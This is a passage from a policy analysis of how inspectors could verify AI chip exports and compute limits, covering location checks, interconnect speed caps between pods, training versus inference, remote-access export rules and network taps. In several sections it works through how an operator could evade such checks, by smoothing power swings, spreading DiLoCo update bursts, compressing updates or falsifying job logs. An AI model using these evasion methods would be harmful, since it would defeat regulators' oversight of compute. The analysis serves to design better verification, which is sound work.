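Nvidia already offers data centres a remote version of some of these tests. Its Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their accelerators for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It gave no start date or list of models. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 accelerators.

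Voltgrid News reports, at second hand, that Nvidia supports the tool's attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Of the three accelerators named in the Super Micro indictment, that would cover the B200, which is a Blackwell chip, but not the older H100 and H200.

To find out where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of time $t$ puts the chip no further away than

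$$d_{\max} = \frac{c \, t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it is less than 600 kilometres away and can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. Slow cables and the chip's own processing time only make it seem further off. A cheat can add delay but can't remove it, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* accordingly considers this approach much harder to fool than satellite positioning, though less precise. A copied key defeats it, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shanghai.

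According to Voltgrid News, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a building inspector could not use it to tell one data centre from its neighbour, or one hall from another.

CSET's 2026 report on tracking AI chips compares physical inspection with other ways of locating them. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, told Tavenner that they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and timed signals met all four criteria. Inspections by video or post, inventory software and the other electronic methods fell short on security. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is more favourable to video as a cheaper secondary check, but warns that an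 operator could stage the scene or show the inspector AI-generated pictures. The August audit, as prosecutors describe it, supports CSET's stricter view.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicions. Treating them as a supplement seems right for export control, where the question is whether a known chip has left its permitted country. The result is much less relevant to a limit on computing power, because a remote tool can only check chips that somebody has enrolled and connected. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that an accelerator in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same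 either way.

Timed signals also give little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges. The alleged replicas appeared at this stage. A genuine server sends no signal while it is boxed, so the lack of a signal does not distinguish it from a replica. Regulators could close some of this gap by requiring every accelerator to come online within, say, 90 days of delivery and sending an inspector to start up any that had not. American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker follows the box or server it is hidden in, so it cannot locate chips that someone has moved to another one.

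### A serial number in a loan filing

Blackwell hardware supports attestation, but reporters traced a Blackwell rack in Shanghai through a written serial number. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the number of a GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's most powerful products, in documents that companies had submitted to Chinese regulators. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, or about $14 million. The reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, as the builder. Shipping Blackwell chips to China has always required an American licence.

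The number was useful because the borrower had a reason to give the right one. A bank that takes a rack as security wants to know which rack it is. Sun and the broker, by contrast, allegedly prepared their stickers to deceive an inspector. An accelerator inspector might therefore learn more from the serial numbers the operator gave to lenders, insurers and repair departments than from those on the declared inventory. Any mismatch between the two sets would be a good reason to open the rack.

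Still, Bloomberg's evidence is a document, and a borrower can deceive a bank with a replica too. A second company had described a server with GB200 chips at the same site when it took out a loan in late 2025, which makes it more likely that Blackwell hardware was there. The rack could be traced only as far as Gigabyte, which declined to say who had first bought it, and how it reached China is unclear. IAPS proposes a central chip registry alongside location checks. If such a registry recorded every sale, investigators with one serial number could identify the last declared owner and ask to see the rack.

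## Can an inspector confirm how the accelerators are networked and configured?

After counting the accelerators and confirming that they are genuine, an inspector still has to find out which of them can work together. Ten thousand accelerators on fast links can train one large model. If the same accelerators are split into about 80 pods with only slow links between them, they can still run models for customers, but training a model that large would be difficult. An inspector can check the wiring on the day of the visit, with some effort. Software settings are harder to confirm because the operator can change many of them as soon as the inspection ends, without touching the hardware.

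### Cables and settings

The physical part of the configuration consists of cables, switches and the optical modules that plug into each end of a fibre. The rest is software settings on the devices.

| What to check | How an inspector can check it | How fast the operator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which racks a cable joins | Follow it by hand, or shine light through it | Minutes per cable |
| The top speed of a link | Read the type of optical module at each end | Minutes per module |
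| The speed a link is set to | Log in to the switch, or send test traffic | Seconds |
| Which accelerators may exchange data | Log in, or try to send data between them | Seconds |
| Firmware version | Ask the device for a signed statement | Minutes, with a restart |
| Disabled features | Try to use them | Anything from seconds to never |

Following every cable by hand would take too long at a large site. A network for 10,000 accelerators with two layers of switches has roughly 20,000 long cables, and tracing them at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours. Many run in thick bundles above the racks. A technician can instead check a sample of cables by unplugging one end of each, shining a red light into the fibre and seeing which connector glows at the other end. This interrupts each link for a few minutes, but the inspector doesn't have to trust any software.

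Logging in to the network management software is much quicker. Switches can identify the devices plugged into them, and the software combines their reports into a map of the whole site. However, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, doubt that a regulator could rely on this software without making tampering easy. They also point out that switches and network cards only receive information about their immediate neighbours. If the operator leaves one switch out of the reports, the map won't show anything behind it.

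An inspector can also send test traffic between two racks and measure how fast it arrives. If it arrives at 400 gigabits per second, the operator can't claim that the racks have only a slow link. A slow result is much weaker evidence, since the operator may have temporarily reduced the link's speed for the inspection.

### Firmware checks

Accelerators, network cards, switches and many optical modules have their own firmware. Altered firmware can report a false version number, so the inspector should ask for attestation, the signed statement described earlier. The H100 can provide one, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

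Confirming that a device runs its maker's firmware doesn't show how the operator has configured it, because that firmware will normally run a link at whatever speed the operator chooses. An old version with a known security flaw also has a valid signature, so the rules would need to set a minimum version for each device. The inspector would need a list of approved versions from every supplier, and some older switches can't produce a signed statement.

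A maker can disable a chip's feature permanently by burning out a tiny fuse, or reversibly by locking the feature in software. Intel, for example, has sold a product called Intel On Demand that unlocks features already present in a customer's processors. An inspector who tries a disabled feature gets the same result whether the maker used a fuse or a lock. To find out whether the feature can be turned back on, the inspector needs the maker's design documents or a laboratory examination of the chip.

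### A slow link between pods

Scher and Thiergart propose replacing the setting with equipment that an inspector can see. Accelerators inside a pod would keep their fast links. Data travelling between pods would pass through this equipment, which has a physical switch that allows either normal speed (400 gigabits per second, for example) or about one megabit per second. Inspectors would check the switch on their visits, and cameras could monitor it between visits. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code, data or models.

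The proposal relies on standard training needing far more communication between pods than inference does. When many copies of a model answer questions, each copy works alone, and only the questions and answers have to enter or leave its pod. During standard training, the copies learn from different data, and after every step they have to combine what they have learned by exchanging updates that contain a number for every parameter in the model.

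Take a pod of 128 accelerators, each producing 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At 4 bytes per token and 8 bits per byte, the pod sends out

$$128 \times 1{,}000 \times 4 \times 8 \approx 4.1 \times 10^6$$

bits per second, or about 4 Mbit/s. Now suppose the operator uses the pod to help train a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of updates is 2 terabytes. Sending it at 10 Mbit/s takes

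$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^7} = 1.6 \times 10^6$$

seconds, or 18.5 days. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) it would take 4.4 hours. A training step usually takes something like ten seconds, so even the faster link would make standard training hopeless. A limit of 10 Mbit/s would still leave more than twice the capacity that this pod needs for inference.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that standard training of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, needs 131 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction, about 1.5 million times the 85 kilobytes per second that inference needs. They suggest a limit of 1 Mbit/s, which takes into account training methods that use less bandwidth, but stress that the figure is only an illustration.

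That limit would be too low for the pod in the example, which produces about three times as many tokens per accelerator as they assumed and uses more bits per token. The requirement will keep rising as hardware gets faster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, propose 1 to 10 Mbit/s, but their rough estimate for 72 recent accelerators running the model DeepSeek-R1 is already above that range, at 1.4 megabytes per second (about 11 Mbit/s). Compression could reduce the requirement a lot, since Scher and Thiergart think a token could take up less than one bit.

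Loading a model into a pod is also difficult, because Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days at 1 Mbit/s. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse these periods to send updates out of the pod, since a single 400 Gbit/s link can carry the 2 terabytes of updates in 40 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe that loading moves data only into the pod, and suggest passing the model through a server the inspectors trust. A one-way link, with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, would prevent updates from leaving by the same route.

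### Searching the edge of a pod

Slow links would also reduce the inspector's work. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, the inspector would only have to confirm that each of about 80 pods has one slow connection to the outside and no others, rather than trace 20,000 cables.

One hidden fibre would let two pods work together, but a large training run needs far more than two. At the speeds used earlier, reaching $10^{25}$ operations in a month takes about 10,000 H100s, so the operator would have to hide a fast connection in nearly 80 pods. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, that is a tenth of all pods. A random sample of 29 pods would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the inspector would still have to recognise the connection.

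Scher and Thiergart worry that a hidden connection could use radio instead of a cable, since 500 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for some training methods. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. O'Gara and colleagues mention that data could also leave an accelerator through the server's ordinary processor instead of the fast links. An inspector therefore has to check every port on the server, including the maintenance ports.

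The operator could also train a model inside one pod without crossing the boundary. A pod of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach $10^{25}$ operations at 40% of peak speed, which is probably slow enough. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training above $10^{24}$ operations, which 128 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators could reach in about three months. An authority enforcing that limit would have to make pods smaller as accelerators get faster. The draft treaty would also initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

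### Training that rarely communicates

The most serious objection is that training may not need fast links for much longer. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each pod trains its own copy of the model alone for perhaps 500 steps. The pods then exchange only the total change to each copy, combine their results and carry on. Other methods compress the updates by rounding the numbers or leaving out the least important ones.

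In the early work that Scher and Thiergart review, DiLoCo matched standard training on a model with 150 million parameters while communicating 500 times less often. In a later test, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with standard training when exchanges were 125 steps apart, and worse still at 500. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), researchers had used variants on models of up to 10 billion parameters by late 2025, and most of this research focused more on how well the models predicted text than on how well they performed tasks after further training.

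Google has since narrowed that gap in the evidence. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, reports performance comparable to standard training on text and image tasks. Groups of accelerators in this version don't have to wait for one another, so a broken chip stops only its own group. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, splitting them into eight groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 80%. Google designed the method to cope with hardware failures, so developers have good commercial reasons to keep improving such methods whatever happens with treaties.

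Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested bandwidth limits on real hardware in July 2026. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, and measured the traffic between them. Standard training of a model with 8 billion parameters used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while text inference used about 10 kilobytes per second. Training with DiLoCo, which exchanged data only every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the proposed alarm level of one megabyte per second.

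This is encouraging, but the simulated operator did not try to hide the bursts. An operator could avoid them by sending the 100 gigabytes at a steady megabyte per second, which would take about 28 hours. Compressing the data a hundredfold as well would cut that to 17 minutes and keep the total below the researchers' other alarm level of 2 gigabytes an hour. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a basic version of DiLoCo. The test also used a small model, and larger models have larger updates.

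The next table applies the same idea to the trillion-parameter model. It assumes that each step takes ten seconds and that a pod can keep computing while it sends its updates. The figures show how many times longer training would take than with unlimited bandwidth.

| Speed limit between pods | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
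| 1 Mbit/s | 1,600,000 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 160,000 | 320 | 3.2 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1,600 | 3.2 | No delay |

If an operator could combine both savings, training at 10 Mbit/s would take only about three times as long, which a determined government might accept. Together, the savings would cut the bandwidth needed for training from about 400,000 times what the example pod uses for inference to eight times.

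The right-hand column is probably too favourable to the cheat. Nobody seems to have shown that 500 steps and hundredfold compression work together on a model of this size without making it worse. The compression result that Scher and Thiergart cite comes from adjusting an existing model, not training a new one. They assume 100 steps between exchanges instead of 500, which would raise the delay at 10 Mbit/s to 16 times. Each pod also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model and its training data structures, roughly 16 terabytes in this case. A pod of 128 H100s has only about 10 terabytes, although 128 B200s have 23.

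An operator could instead split the model itself between pods, so that each pod computes a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1 Mbit/s limit would restrict training done this way to 12.5 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama. They warn that models designed to get around the limit might do better.

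Scher and Thiergart think better training methods are unlikely to close the gap completely, but say the limits may have to change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic and says such limits may quickly become less effective. The calculation above supports a view between these two. A limit near 1 Mbit/s with compressed tokens still looks useful against 2026 methods, but 1 Gbit/s already looks too loose.

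### Work that blurs the line with inference

Some training consists mostly of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Isolated pods could generate the attempts and send them out as ordinary text, and a single pod could do the learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would stop this. The other pods would regularly need the improved model, and sending a trillion-parameter model at 10 Mbit/s takes 18.5 days. The operator would therefore want to send it during the high-speed loading periods, so the trusted server has to check that the rules allow each model, as well as which way the data is going.

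Legitimate inference can also need more bandwidth when it generates images instead of text. Image generation on the four accelerators in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, just under their limit. At the same rate per accelerator, a pod of 128 would send at least 22 megabytes per second (180 Mbit/s) unless it compressed the images further. A limit high enough for that pod would not slow the compressed training run in the table. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining most pods to text and supervising the others more closely, but they admit that blocking images would be costly.

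Large operators increasingly spread inference over many accelerators. One arrangement in IETF's *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a draft standard for testing networks, divides a model between 96 accelerators, which would fit in a pod of 128. A later draft, Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues' *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (2026), covers systems with hundreds or thousands. These larger systems often read the prompt on one group of accelerators and write the answer on another. For Llama 3.1 405B, the intermediate data passed between the groups is about half a megabyte per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens would take over an hour to transfer at 10 Mbit/s. Under a pod limit, the operator would have to run both stages in the same pod and might lose some efficiency.

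### Limits built into the chip

A manufacturer could build the limit into the accelerator. In a "fixed set" design, each chip communicates at full speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips, and very slowly with everything else. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which the chips check for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find any. In a more flexible version, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the others before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips allowed in the group.

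The limit would then stay in force between visits without anyone watching a switch. But accelerators fail, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely replace a broken chip in a fixed set as an open problem. They also point out that a cheat would need to tamper with only a few chips, which could collect the combined updates from one pod and pass them to another.

The United States set a much milder limit in its 2022 export rules, which took link speed into account. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 whose fast links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. American officials dropped link speed from the main criteria in 2023. A manufacturer can therefore sell chips with slower links, but the H800's links were still far faster than Scher and Thiergart would allow.

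Ansari describes an idea, which arose from a BIS request for comment, to limit traffic outside an approved pod to less than one gigabyte per second. That is 8,000 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. At just under that speed, the 2 terabytes of updates would take about 33 minutes to send. Since 500 steps take 83 minutes, DiLoCo could work around the limit without compression. Ansari rates networking limits in the chip as speculative, but thinks external limits on cluster size are feasible in the near term.

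With a fixed set, an inspector visiting the data centre cannot confirm that the circuits enforce the limit as described, that the factory made the chip to that design, or that no secret command lifts the limit. The inspector has to trust the manufacturer on these points. If the limit is in firmware, the inspector must also trust the manufacturer never to sign a version without it, even under pressure from its own government. Baker and colleagues treat untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features in chips, and they list checking a scan of a finished chip against its design as an unsolved research problem.

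A firmware limit could probably be ready soonest, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a skilled attacker might defeat that kind of control by exploiting a single weak point. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, all of which check separately for permission to operate. This would make physical tampering harder, but an inspector would still have to trust the company that designed the blocks.

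Scher and Thiergart's equipment requires less trust because the inspectorate could build it, or buy several units and take one apart. The parts could be old and simple enough for both sides of a treaty to examine, since Ethernet already ran at 10 Mbit/s in the 1980s. The equipment would also work with accelerators already in their racks. It matters, however, that the equipment is separate hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype was software on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable".

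Physical inspection could also make chip-level limits easier to rely on. CNAS (2024) suggests that chips designed to show permanent signs of any tampering might be secure enough if inspectors can visit occasionally. Inspectors would check a sample of chips for damage, so the limits would not have to depend on an unbreakable design. This would help against an operator who alters the chips, but not against a manufacturer who left a way around the limit in the original design.

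## What does a physical inspection leave unknown about use, users and undeclared sites?

An inspector could find every declared accelerator, confirm that they are genuine and trace the links between them, and still not know whether the operator was training a banned model on them or renting them to a banned customer, because the racks would look the same either way. The inspector would also learn nothing about accelerators in an undeclared building.

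### The same racks for different work

Accelerators mostly multiply matrices, and both training and inference consist largely of this. To train a model, a program runs text through it, measures the errors in its predictions, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to them, and adjusts the parameters. To answer a customer, the program only has to run text through the model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes two. With a model of 400 billion parameters, $10^{25}$ operations are therefore enough to train on

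$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 4 \times 10^{11}} \approx 4 \times 10^{12}$$

tokens, or to process about three times as many tokens for customers. The same 10,000 H100s could do either job, and the operator switches between them by loading a different program, which takes minutes.

Weather forecasts and simulations of molecules run on the same chips too. The chip model is sometimes a clue to this kind of use, because many scientific programs need 64-bit numbers. Nvidia's GB300 processes these at about a thirtieth of the speed of the GB200, so an inspector who found a hall full of GB300s would have good reason to doubt that it was used mainly for climate simulation. The inspector could not draw the same conclusion from a hall of H100s or GB200s.

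An operator can switch a data centre from inference to training without altering anything a building inspector would look at. Building inspectors have an easier job because most uses of a building change the building. An owner who turns a warehouse into a nightclub has to add a bar, a dance floor and enough exits for a crowd, and neighbours will notice people queuing outside. The International Building Code bases the expected number of people on how a space is used, allowing one for every half a square metre of standing room but only one for every 14 square metres of office.

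Some rules would forbid using an approved model for certain purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a scheme for treaties between rival states, treats breaking such a rule as the hardest violation to catch. The hardware and the model are both legal, so only the text going in and out of the model would reveal the violation.

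### Power, traffic and logs

Training and inference leave different traces when nobody is trying to hide them. In standard training, thousands of accelerators compute at the same time and then wait for the network, so the site's power use rises and falls with every step. Meta noticed swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3 models. Power use for inference tends to follow customer demand, which drops at night.

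An operator can hide the swings quite easily. Suppose 10,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, and the draw falls by 40% for one second in every ten-second step. Filling each dip takes 5.6 megawatts for one second, or about 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which is very little for a site with backup batteries. The operator could also give the accelerators meaningless calculations to do while they wait. An inspector can't treat a smooth load as suspicious, because honest operators also have reasons to smooth their power use. Sudden swings are hard on generators and the grid, and Nvidia builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 racks to reduce them. Imitating the night-time lull is more of a burden, because the operator has to slow the training down. At an average of 70% of full speed, a 30-day run would take 43 days.

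Traffic inside the site is a better clue, since standard training needs far more of it than inference does, but methods such as DiLoCo reduce the difference. Traffic to and from the outside is easier to fake, because encryption hides its contents and an operator could simulate customers by having a computer in another building send requests all day.

An inspector could answer most of their questions from the logs of the software that assigns work, which list each job, the account that ordered it and the accelerators it used. But the operator controls that software and could falsify the logs. An inspector can make this harder by comparing the logs with electricity readings, invoices and what the staff remember, because the operator then needs several false records that agree.

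Baker and colleagues would use power sensors to estimate a site's total computing and check whether the declared work accounts for all of it, a more modest task than guessing the type of work. But they list predicting the power use of a given workload as an unsolved problem, and they expect that operators could probably get around methods based on chips, taps or sensors until research makes substantial progress.

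Analysis of power use can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of honest sites each month, an authority watching 500 sites would open about 25 groundless investigations a month. An unusual power pattern would therefore be a poor basis for a penalty, though it is a good reason to ask for the logs.

### The customer who never enters the building

A company in Shanghai can rent accelerators in Malaysia and control them over the internet. No chip enters China, and nobody from the company has to visit the data centre. For years, American export law did not restrict this. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

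Remote customers occasionally turn up in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training a model on about 300 rented servers. A guard at the door might have noticed the suitcases, but the engineers could have stayed at home and sent the data over the internet, because a 10 Gbit/s connection can carry 100 terabytes in less than a day.

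The United States closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the public comments on it. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

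Its central requirement is a licence. A company needs one to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies a "significant" amount of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The TPP of a chip is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 comes to about 15,800, so the threshold is

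$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

About 300 GB200s would fill just over four racks. At 40% of peak speed, they would take nearly 13 months to reach $10^{25}$ operations, as would a group of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

| Duty | Who has to meet it | What a site visit could check |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence before supplying chips to a data centre known to serve such customers above the threshold | The exporter, or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips | Whether the site is big enough to cross the threshold |
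| Get a licence if a data centre starts serving them above the threshold later | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer | Almost nothing, since no hardware has to move |
| Get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to go on serving existing customers of this kind | The data centre | Whether the chips are there, but not whom they serve |
| Investigate customers, including their direct and indirect owners | Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters | Whether the files exist, but not whether they are true |
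| Get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter, or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips | Whether the chips on site match the licences |
| Report on chips sent to those five countries under the exemption for American companies | The exporter, or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips | Whether the reported chips arrived |

Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that the reports are monthly. They are a condition of the exemption for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent in the five countries, not of the licence for remote access. The official summary of the rule mentions licences, reports and customer checks, but no duty to undergo audits or site inspections. BIS can still carry out end-use checks under its existing powers. It also decides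 licences case by case and can attach conditions to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), a separate rule on chip sales to China, relies both on outside laboratories to test the chips before export and on customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The laboratories can measure a chip's speed, but they cannot determine who will log in to it after export.

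An inspector checking the November threshold would need business records as well as access to the data hall. The inspector would first have to compare the customer contracts with the payments, then find out how many accelerators each customer could use, and finally trace every customer's ultimate parent through company registers, which may be in several countries.

Resellers make this harder. Suppose a site rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Singapore, which sublets 800 to a company in Shanghai, with a combined TPP of about 12.6 million, just over the threshold. The rule covers indirect access, so the data centre has to look beyond the reseller, but its records may show only the Singaporean company. The inspector would need the reseller's records to learn more.

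Counting chips is still useful for small sites, because a data centre with 500 H100s can't exceed the threshold by itself, whoever its customers are. However, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten sites that each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company would together reach $10^{25}$ operations in about six weeks. If the company connected them itself, using a method like DiLoCo, it isn't clear that the sites would count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines sites.

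The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s abroad for its recommendations without the data centre needing a licence, but the data centre would need one if the retailer used the same chips to train a chatbot. An inspector looking at the racks could not tell which the retailer was doing.

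### Records that the operator cannot rewrite

To check use directly, an inspector needs a record of the work that the operator can't change afterwards. For each job, the operator could save the code, the data, the resulting model and a list of the accelerators used. It could then send the inspectorate a hash of this record, a short fingerprint like the one attestation uses for firmware, and keep the record itself on site. If an inspector asks for the record months later, the operator has to produce data that gives the same hash.

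This would prove that the operator didn't rewrite the record after hearing about the inspection, though the record may have been false from the start. Hashing is an old and reliable technique, so an authority could demand such records now. The authority would still have to decide what a complete record contains and find another way to test whether the contents are true.

One such test is to re-run part of the work on computers that the inspector trusts. Suppose a training run takes 30 days on 10,000 accelerators, in about 259,000 steps of ten seconds each, and the operator has fabricated a tenth of the recorded steps. Re-running 29 random steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one fabricated step. On a trusted cluster of 128 accelerators of the same type, those 29 steps would take about six hours.

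But each test has to start from a saved copy of the model as it was at that point in training. For the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, a copy with all the data structures used in training takes up roughly 16 terabytes, and saving one after every step would take over four million terabytes. Saving one every 500 steps would take only about 8,300 terabytes, but the inspector would then have to run 500 steps to get from one copy to the next, and the same sample of 29 would occupy the trusted cluster for more than four months. The inspectorate would need a bigger cluster, a smaller sample or a method that checks smaller pieces of the calculation.

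Re-running doesn't always give identical results either. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips often use different orders. The inspector therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a cheat may be able to hide something within them. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an open problem. They also say that states would still have to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure. A national regulator could probably try re-running now with a cooperative company, but the method isn't ready for use against a hostile state.

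Even a perfect match would only show that the declared work was real. To rule out other work on the same chips, the inspector has to compare the declared total with what the site could have done, and this depends on the count of accelerators. Suppose the operator says that 10,000 H100s ran at 40% of peak speed for 30 days, as in the earlier example. If they really managed 45%, they performed another

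$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.05 \times 2.6 \times 10^6 = 1.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training above $10^{24}$, so an error of five percentage points could conceal a banned run every month. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable rate for a given workload as another unsolved problem. An inspector with a perfect inventory would still be uncertain about use for this reason.

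### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data that passes along a link, for example by splitting off a little of the light in a fibre. This gives the inspector evidence that doesn't come from the operator's own software. Companies will object to an outsider copying their models and their customers' conversations, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is mainly an attempt to deal with that objection:

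1. Simple devices on the links compute hashes of the traffic and pass only the hashes to the inspecting side.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or keeps what it needs to reproduce that traffic exactly.
3. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator enters the matching data into a computer with no outside connection.
5. That computer checks the data and gives only an answer in a form both sides have agreed, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

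In principle, this could identify each piece of work and the hardware that did it. The operator could also label each hash with the job it belongs to, and inspectors could test those labels against the data. The volume of data would be a problem, since a link running constantly at 400 Gbit/s carries over 4,000 terabytes a day. A pod restricted to 1 Mbit/s could send only about 11 gigabytes a day, so bandwidth limits would make taps much easier to use.

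Taps can't record traffic on untapped links or calculations that never leave a chip. The draft's author wants to build the system from existing parts within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, but the design is still open to basic criticism. Baker and colleagues think that taps could be added to existing accelerators, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They also list as unsolved the central analysis, which is to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the claimed work. As of 2026, taps for this purpose still appear to be at the design stage.

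Under such a scheme, physical inspectors would have to check that the taps are on the right cables, that no cable bypasses them and that nobody has swapped the devices. *A system overview* proposes that the inspecting side constantly watch the tap cables and the people entering the site, and occasionally examine samples of other equipment. Even after an inspection, neither side would trust a chip made by the other. To catch faults and tampering, several devices from different suppliers would compute the same hashes and compare the results.

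When the hashes don't match, the cause could be cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. The draft warns that an agreement would soon collapse if one side treated every error as a deliberate violation, and that a cheat could blame real violations on faulty equipment. Before relying on the system, both sides would therefore need to test it for common errors and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

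For the next few years, people may be a better source of information than any of this equipment. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They are less sure how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Both methods seem particularly promising for identifying hidden customers. A salesperson who negotiated with a company in Shanghai knows who the customer is, even if the contract names a reseller in Singapore.

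### Sites that nobody declared

Finding no violations at 50 declared sites is no evidence against the existence of an undeclared 51st site. An operator might even prefer to keep its declared sites fully compliant and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

Satellites and electricity records can help to find a large site, but small groups of chips scattered over many buildings would take a huge number of visits to find, as the study of grid monitoring showed. Shavit, IAPS, and Scher and Thiergart would instead use some form of chip tracking, so that the authority knows how many accelerators should exist and can ask where the rest are:

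$$N_{\text{missing}} = N_{\text{made}} - N_{\text{found}} - N_{\text{destroyed}}$$

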